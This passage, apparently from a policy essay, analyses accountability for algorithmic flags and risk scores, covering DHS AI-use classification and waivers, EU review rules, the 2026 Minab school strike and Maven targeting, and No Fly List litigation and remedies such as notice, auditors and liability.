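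The argument over Anduril's surveillance towers is about an earlier step, the alert. CBP has deployed more than 350 of the towers and ordered over 200 longer-range ones, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*. DHS says that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that the alert is the principal basis for sending agents, and that even an encounter with them can significantly affect a migrant's rights.

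Froude is right about the decision to send agents, who often have no other reason to go to that spot. The decision to arrest someone is different, because once agents arrive they can see and question the person. DHS's view makes more sense if the safeguards are meant to prevent mistakes, since a false alarm about a cow mostly wastes the agents' time. But OMB's definition covers any decision or action with a significant effect, including a correct one.

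DHS has treated human review inconsistently. Its entry for a CBP tool that searches social media, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, also describes an officer or analyst who checks the results, and states that the output is "not used as the sole basis" for a decision. Yet DHS classed this tool as high-impact. This classification reflects the better reading of the memo, because an output can be a principal basis for a decision without being the only one.

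In the department's favour, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The finding concerned the completeness of the entries, not whether the classifications were right or the tools accurate.

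### Waiving the rules

Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular high-impact system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. The prohibited uses include improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals" and improper predictions of future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a prohibition with "its own off switch" is not a rule.

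A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer can't use the directive to escape OMB's conditions. But M-25-21 contains no general ban on mass monitoring. Where no other law forbids it, the only prohibition may be the department's own, which a single official can now waive. Bowman noted that the directive requires no independent review and no notice to Congress or the public, and sets no expiry date. The same month, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. ICE says it will assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive.

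### One flag under each test

Suppose a second, more careful officer reads Marta's whole booking, considers innocent explanations for the cash payment and still decides on a search. The table compares her review with the first officer's 30-second one. The ETIAS row is for a case in which Marta's flag arose from an application for travel authorisation, and the last row is for one in which Marta flew to the United States and CBP used a similar model.

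| Test | What matters | Officer agrees after 30 seconds | Officer examines the file and agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive | Whether a person really took part in the decision | Probably a machine's decision | A person's decision |
| SCHUFA reasoning, if courts extend it to police | How strongly officers draw on the score | The score is probably the decision | Depends on how often such reviews change the result |
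| Passenger-data ruling | Whether the model can change itself, and the quality of the review | Unlawful | Unlawful if the model changes itself; otherwise uncertain |
| ETIAS | Whether an official assessed the application individually | Refusal unlawful | Refusal possible |
| AI Act ban on crime prediction | The information behind the score | Possibly banned | Possibly banned |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | The purpose of the system | Applies | Applies |
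| M-25-21 | Whether the score is "a principal basis" | Should be high-impact, but the agency decides | Agency can more easily say it is not |

The officer's care matters most under the Directive and ETIAS, where it can determine whether the law treats the risk score as the decision. It does not affect whether the AI Act applies. Under M-25-21, the agency classifies the system as a whole, usually before anyone has reviewed Marta's file. CBP could therefore describe the careful officer's review in its inventory even if the hurried officer handled most cases.

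The answers change again if Marta was flagged by a rule that analysts wrote by hand, such as one that selects everyone who pays cash within three days of departure. The passenger-data ruling allows such a rule, provided that it is targeted, proportionate and non-discriminatory and that someone properly reviews each match. A traveller flagged in Europe would therefore have less legal protection against a written rule than against a learned model, but she would still have a right to human review. In the United States, M-25-21 would no longer apply, because such a rule does not count as AI. Replacing the model with a written rule would remove the memo's safeguards, even if the rule flagged the same people.

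## Who answers when a flag leads to harm?

Suppose Marta complains about the search that made her miss her train. There are four reasons she might not get an answer, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Many people had a part in the search. An airline supplied the data, engineers trained the model, a manager set the threshold at 0.7 and an officer agreed with the flag after 30 seconds. Perhaps none of them did enough to deserve the blame. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that citizens can still hold each official personally responsible for his or her own part.

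The engineers might say that nobody could have foreseen Marta's score. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, its makers and operators may be unable to do either. Blaming them then seems unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

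The authority might instead discipline the officer who clicked "agree". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, the operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for an accident and so protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the pilots received much of the blame after the autopilot had abruptly handed them control.

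Or the authority might refuse to tell Marta that a score existed. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes deliberate secrecy from other kinds of opacity, such as the difficulty of reading code or interpreting a learned model. Secrecy can defeat a complaint even if everyone in the office knows that one person was at fault.

Officials can also claim that a model is too complicated to explain when they do not want to publish its rules.

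### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils, although many reports call it a girls' school.

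Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins. UN investigators found that this strike and another on the same day killed at least 178 civilians, 22 of them in the other strike, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves at least 156 for Minab, the same as the prosecutor's count, which is the most detailed of these figures.

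The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). US databases continued to list the site as military.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building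 several times without correcting the entry.

The imagery was also seven years old, according to the New York Times, but its age alone may not explain the mistake. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, so anyone who looked closely at a picture from 2019 should have seen a school.

Planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, suggests targets, and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, writes that staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, now took minutes.

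US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had longer than that to examine each target, because Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had compiled much of its list over decades. Even so, officials told Bloomberg that the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken that person about 167 hours. No one from any such team in the Defense Department looked at the Minab site before the launch.

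US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but commanders don't have to use it. It is unclear whether anyone ordered it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

In July, CNN cited three sources who said senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence on their targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted in Common Dreams). Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead out of "expediency" because they wanted targets ready for the start of the war.

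### Human error and Maven's part in it

Early reports largely attributed the strike on the Minab school to human error rather than software. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo also considered human error the key factor and thought Claude, the Anthropic model connected to Maven, was unlikely to have been the main cause.

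In September, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry. According to Torpey's summary, the officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Some staff had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it was not clear why.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

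The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. As the March reports said, people left the wrong label in the database long before Maven recommended the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also explained why nobody caught the mistake later. A planner who believes the software rejects old records has less reason to check them herself. The software can then contribute to a death without malfunctioning, because its users rely on it for a check it does not perform.

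Whether that trust was reasonable depends on what the system did and what its users had been told. Bo writes that platforms of this kind can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. If Maven had that function, someone may have failed to configure it properly. But after the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This suggests the earlier version lacked such a check or had a weaker one.

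CNN's sources complicate this account because, according to The New Arab, the ignored warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. The warnings may have appeared in a different program from the one staff trusted, or covered the whole list without naming the school. Commanders may also have seen them when planners did not. The public accounts don't show which explanation is correct, and all the sources have interests to protect. Officers look less culpable if the software misled them, while Palantir looks better if the data was wrong.

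*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition in images, not the kind of error that occurred in Minab, where the false label was already in the database.

Nobody has said publicly why Maven recommended the site, how highly the site ranked or whether users could see the date of the imagery. Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

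Public evidence also doesn't show whether the school would have survived if planners had worked without Maven. They would have had the same false label. But faster planning lets more old labels through in the same time. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If one label in 500 were wrong, a list of 13,000 targets would contain about 26 mistakes, compared with about two in a list of 1,000.

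### The UN findings and the unpublished report

In September, the UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the base. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes this as intentional targeting of a school, which is easy to misread. The mission found that US forces intended to hit the building and were reckless about whether it was civilian, but it did not find that they knew it was a school and chose it for that reason.

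Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for attacks on civilians in the *Galić* case, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The mission's finding is not legally binding, but prosecutors could later use the mission's evidence.

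The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. President Trump blamed Iran in March, said in June that "mistakes are made", and told Fox News in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

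### Which of the four problems explains Minab?

The problem of many hands explains much of this case. The analyst who saw the change did not control the target database, and the people who maintained it never saw the analyst's note. Other officials let the database's replacement fall behind schedule or cut the teams that might have examined the site. None of them chose to attack a school, but Thompson's argument applies to each of them, and most strongly to any commander who knew the data were old and approved the targets anyway. If CNN's sources are right, at least some people did enough to be blamed individually.

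The responsibility gap explains much less. Matthias was writing about machines whose behaviour nobody can predict, but it was easy to foresee that a ten-year-old label might be wrong. A gap might still exist if the part of Maven that recommended the site used a learned model and nobody can reconstruct why it made the recommendation. Even then, commanders decided to rely on the recommendation, and they could have foreseen the danger of doing so without checking it.

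No officer has become a public scapegoat so far, but the explanations offered tend to focus on the people nearest the software. An official finding of "overreliance on AI" would make it easier to blame the staff who trusted Maven than the leaders who demanded 1,000 targets in a day and left one person to consider civilian harm. According to Amnesty, Anthropic's chief executive pointed to an unnamed human who makes the final decision. Elish's concept is a useful warning about where the eventual report might place blame.

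People can also blame software to deflect questions about themselves, as Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). If journalists blamed Palantir's system, a commander could escape blame, just as Palantir could if they blamed an analyst.

Secrecy is the main obstacle at present. The investigation's nearly finished report could show how far the other three problems apply, but the families in Minab and most of the public can't read it. One US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved many layers. That would help justify a long investigation, but it is a weaker reason for holding back the report until after an election.

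### The No Fly List

The people killed in Minab had no chance to contest the label given to their school before the missiles struck. Someone on the US No Fly List can object, but has to dispute a prediction without seeing most of the evidence for it.

Officials nominate people to the list, and no public evidence shows that a computer scores them, but the legal difficulty is the same as with a risk score. One criterion covers anyone who poses a threat of committing a violent act of terrorism and is capable of carrying it out, even if they have not been charged with anything. In a 2015 filing in a case brought by 13 US citizens and permanent residents, Justice Department lawyers described placement on the list as a "predictive judgment".

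The plaintiffs had all been refused boarding, and for years the government would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. In June 2014, Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that this process gave them no meaningful way to clear their names. The government then told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list, which shows that a lawsuit can produce an answer that an ordinary complaint could not. These results don't give an error rate for the list, because people who sue are not a random sample and some of the seven may once have been listed for good reasons.

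Since 2015, the government has also let US citizens and permanent residents who are refused boarding and apply for redress learn whether they are on the list and ask for reasons. Officials provide an unclassified summary when they think they can, but they may omit the most important evidence and sometimes give no reasons at all.

Four of the original plaintiffs, including Faisal Kashem, argued that this was still unfair. They wanted the full reasons, the evidence and a hearing where they could question witnesses. Their experts objected that the government had never shown its predictions were reliable. One expert, Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, said he had seen no sign that officials had tested their method scientifically.

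In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled for the government. The judges weighed the plaintiffs' interest in travelling, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards and the government's interest in security. They found the procedures adequate given the danger of disclosing secrets, though they accepted that the procedures could lead to errors. They also rejected the claim that the criteria were too vague.

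The court needed some idea of how often the list is wrong to weigh the risk of a mistake properly, but the government had published no error rate. An error rate of one in 100 would make the case for secrecy much stronger than one in three. The judges therefore had to weigh a detailed account of the damage disclosure could do against an unmeasured risk to innocent people.

A government can also avoid answering for a flag by withdrawing it after the person sues. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, says FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the No Fly List and offered to remove him if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland, Oregon. He refused. He also says that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013, and in 2016 the government took him off the list without explanation and asked the courts to dismiss his claim as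 moot.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's lawsuit over his placement on the No Fly List continue. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The justices pointed out that the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. They did not decide whether his allegations were true or whether he had ever belonged on the list.

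Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, was listed because an FBI agent misunderstood a form in 2004 and ticked the wrong boxes. She sued in 2006, but the government repeatedly cited secrecy, and the mistake came to light only during preparation for a trial in December 2013. Revealing it did not expose any intelligence method. Her case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that secrecy can keep even a simple one hidden for years.

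### The case for secrecy and the replies

Security agencies have serious reasons to conceal some of what they know. Explaining a flag might identify an informant or reveal that investigators were reading a suspect's messages. If people could find out whether they were on the No Fly List, a terrorist group could have several members ask and then send one who was not listed. If a commander published the weaknesses of a target database, an enemy could exploit them, for example by putting weapons in buildings that the database lists as civilian.

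These reasons may justify withholding particular facts, but rarely the whole subject. Telling Ibrahim that an agent had filled in a form wrongly would not have exposed a source. Iran already knows where the school stood, when the missiles hit and what the satellite images showed, so the Pentagon could say whether anyone ordered vetting and how old the imagery was without revealing much. About two dozen Democratic senators have asked for such an unclassified account, and in a letter quoted by Cohen they write that there is "no justification" for withholding one.

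The agencies can argue that enemies combine individually harmless facts to learn secrets, and that an outsider cannot judge which fact would give a secret away. That is true, and it is a good reason to let someone with access to the secrets decide what to disclose, but that person need not be someone whose mistakes the facts would reveal. A general from outside Central Command led the Minab inquiry, but Central Command received the findings in April and has held them since.

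"Whisper" stops depend on a smaller but potentially more misleading kind of secrecy. When an agency refuses to give a reason, the person at least knows that one exists, but a driver who is told that the truck was drifting has no cause to ask about a federal flag.

### Notice and reasons

People can't contest a flag they don't know about, so notice has to come before any other individual remedy, though it can be delayed. US wiretap law normally requires notice to the people named in an order within 90 days of the end of the surveillance, although a judge can postpone it. A similar rule could require the Border Patrol to tell drivers after a search that a flag had prompted it, unless a judge agreed that an investigation was still active.

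Notifying people of their scores would help most with secrecy. It would do little about the problem of many hands, since Marta could learn that she had a score of 0.82 and still have nobody to hold responsible for it.

Telling people why they were flagged helps them correct the facts. If the authority told Marta that it had flagged her for paying in cash and booking late, she could show that her card had stopped working and that she was travelling to a funeral. The EU's highest court required something close to this in its 2022 judgment on passenger data. The authorities don't have to reveal their criteria, but a traveller must be able to understand how they work in enough detail to decide whether to go to court. The court that hears the case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence.

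Knowing the accurate reason for a flag may still be little help in challenging a prediction. Kashem could dispute a claim that he had met a particular person, but he could hardly prove that he would not commit a crime in future. He would need to know how often people with similar records had gone on to commit crimes, which is information about the method rather than about him.

### Auditors who can see the secrets

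In certain British security cases, a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, challenges secret evidence in a closed hearing on behalf of the person who cannot see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate usually can't discuss it with that person, who may be the only one who knows the innocent explanation. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that people detained as terrorist suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

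An auditor can look across thousands of cases, while an advocate handles one at a time, so the auditor is better placed to find a faulty rule or a stale database. An auditor with access to both American systems could have compared the analyst's notes with the target list and found the same building recorded as a school in one and a base in the other. In a less dangerous setting, DHS's inspector general used inside access to find AI uses missing from the department's reporting.

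Auditors need protection from the officials they examine. In 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that US strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme, contradicting the president. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job, which gives its analysts a reason to be careful about reporting bad news. CNN's sources link the episode to the Pentagon's failure to order the agency's usual in-depth review of the Minab strike. A US official disputes this and says the independent investigation was meant to replace the review.

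Besides access, an auditor would therefore need a fixed term, a deadline, and a duty to send findings to the agency and a legislative committee at the same time. This would not guarantee publication, but the agency could no longer stop the report by withholding it.

### Publishing the number of false flags

If the agency in Section 2's worked example published its totals of true and false flags, the public would learn its precision, but an attacker would not learn his chance of getting through. That chance depends on how many threats the system missed, a number the agency could keep secret and may not know. Agencies often say that error counts would help attackers, but this confuses false flags with missed threats.

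Detailed figures, such as flags by airport and hour, might reveal where checks are weakest, so an agency would do better to publish national totals once a year. Germany already publishes such totals for its passenger-data system, apparently without making the system useless.

The No Fly List's error rate is hard to measure because, if a listed person never attacks an aircraft, the prediction may have been wrong or the flight ban may have worked. The government could still have a second panel judge a sample of nominations without knowing the first decision, count how often a review removes someone, and track what people do after they are removed. None of these would give a true error rate, but with all three, the judges in *Kashem* would have had much more information than they did.

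The same applies to targeting. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. Counting strikes on wrongly labelled buildings would show whether Maven's new checks have reduced them.

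### Making the deploying body pay

If the body that uses a system is liable for the harm, as Bexar County was for Alek Schott's stop, the victim doesn't have to work out which of many people caused it. This also protects the officer who acted on the flag from taking all the blame, and gives the agency a financial reason to test what it buys. The agency's contract with the supplier can settle how much the supplier repays.

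Suing individual officials is a weaker route. Muhammad Tanvir and other Muslim men alleged that FBI agents had used the No Fly List to punish them for refusing to become informants. In 2020 the Supreme Court let them seek damages from the agents personally under a religious freedom law. Lower courts later dismissed the claims because the agents had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke clearly established law.

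Legal liability is much harder to establish in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the 290 dead sued the US government and the makers of the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because US law bars claims against the government that arise from combat, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. Families in Minab would probably face the same bar in an American court and have to depend on a political settlement.

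A reasonable argument for the bar is that judges are badly placed to second-guess decisions made under fire, and that commanders who fear lawsuits might hesitate when delay gets people killed. That argument is weaker when planners had a target on file for years and had time to check it. A legislature could keep the immunity for decisions in battle and create a compensation fund for errors in planned strikes, paid from the responsible command's budget. The payments might be too small to change a superpower's behaviour, but the fund's administrators would at least have to establish what went wrong in each case.

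### Rules that forbid the use

Compensation can't undo a death, so some critics want firm prohibitions. One model is the EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling alone. If enforced, the ban avoids disputes about blame by stopping the practice, but it doesn't apply to the armed forces.

A ban on Maven would have left the false label in the database. It might also have removed a useful check, since software could compare every target with public maps and send doubtful ones to a person for review. A command has a duty to verify its intelligence whether or not it uses AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to do so.

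Narrower prohibitions fit the evidence better. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) argues for a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. After Minab, US forces struck thousands more targets while only a handful of officers knew the lessons from the investigators' interviews. A pause would have let planners look for other old labels first, but a commander would resist it because it would also give Iran time to recover.

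Another rule, applied before any harm occurs, could forbid planners to put a fixed target on a strike list unless someone had confirmed its current use within, say, the past year. If only 600 of 1,000 proposed targets met that condition, commanders would have to start with those or wait, losing some surprise and speed. An exception for an imminent attack would be hard to avoid, but the law could require the commander who invoked it to sign for each target by name, so that investigators would know whom to question.
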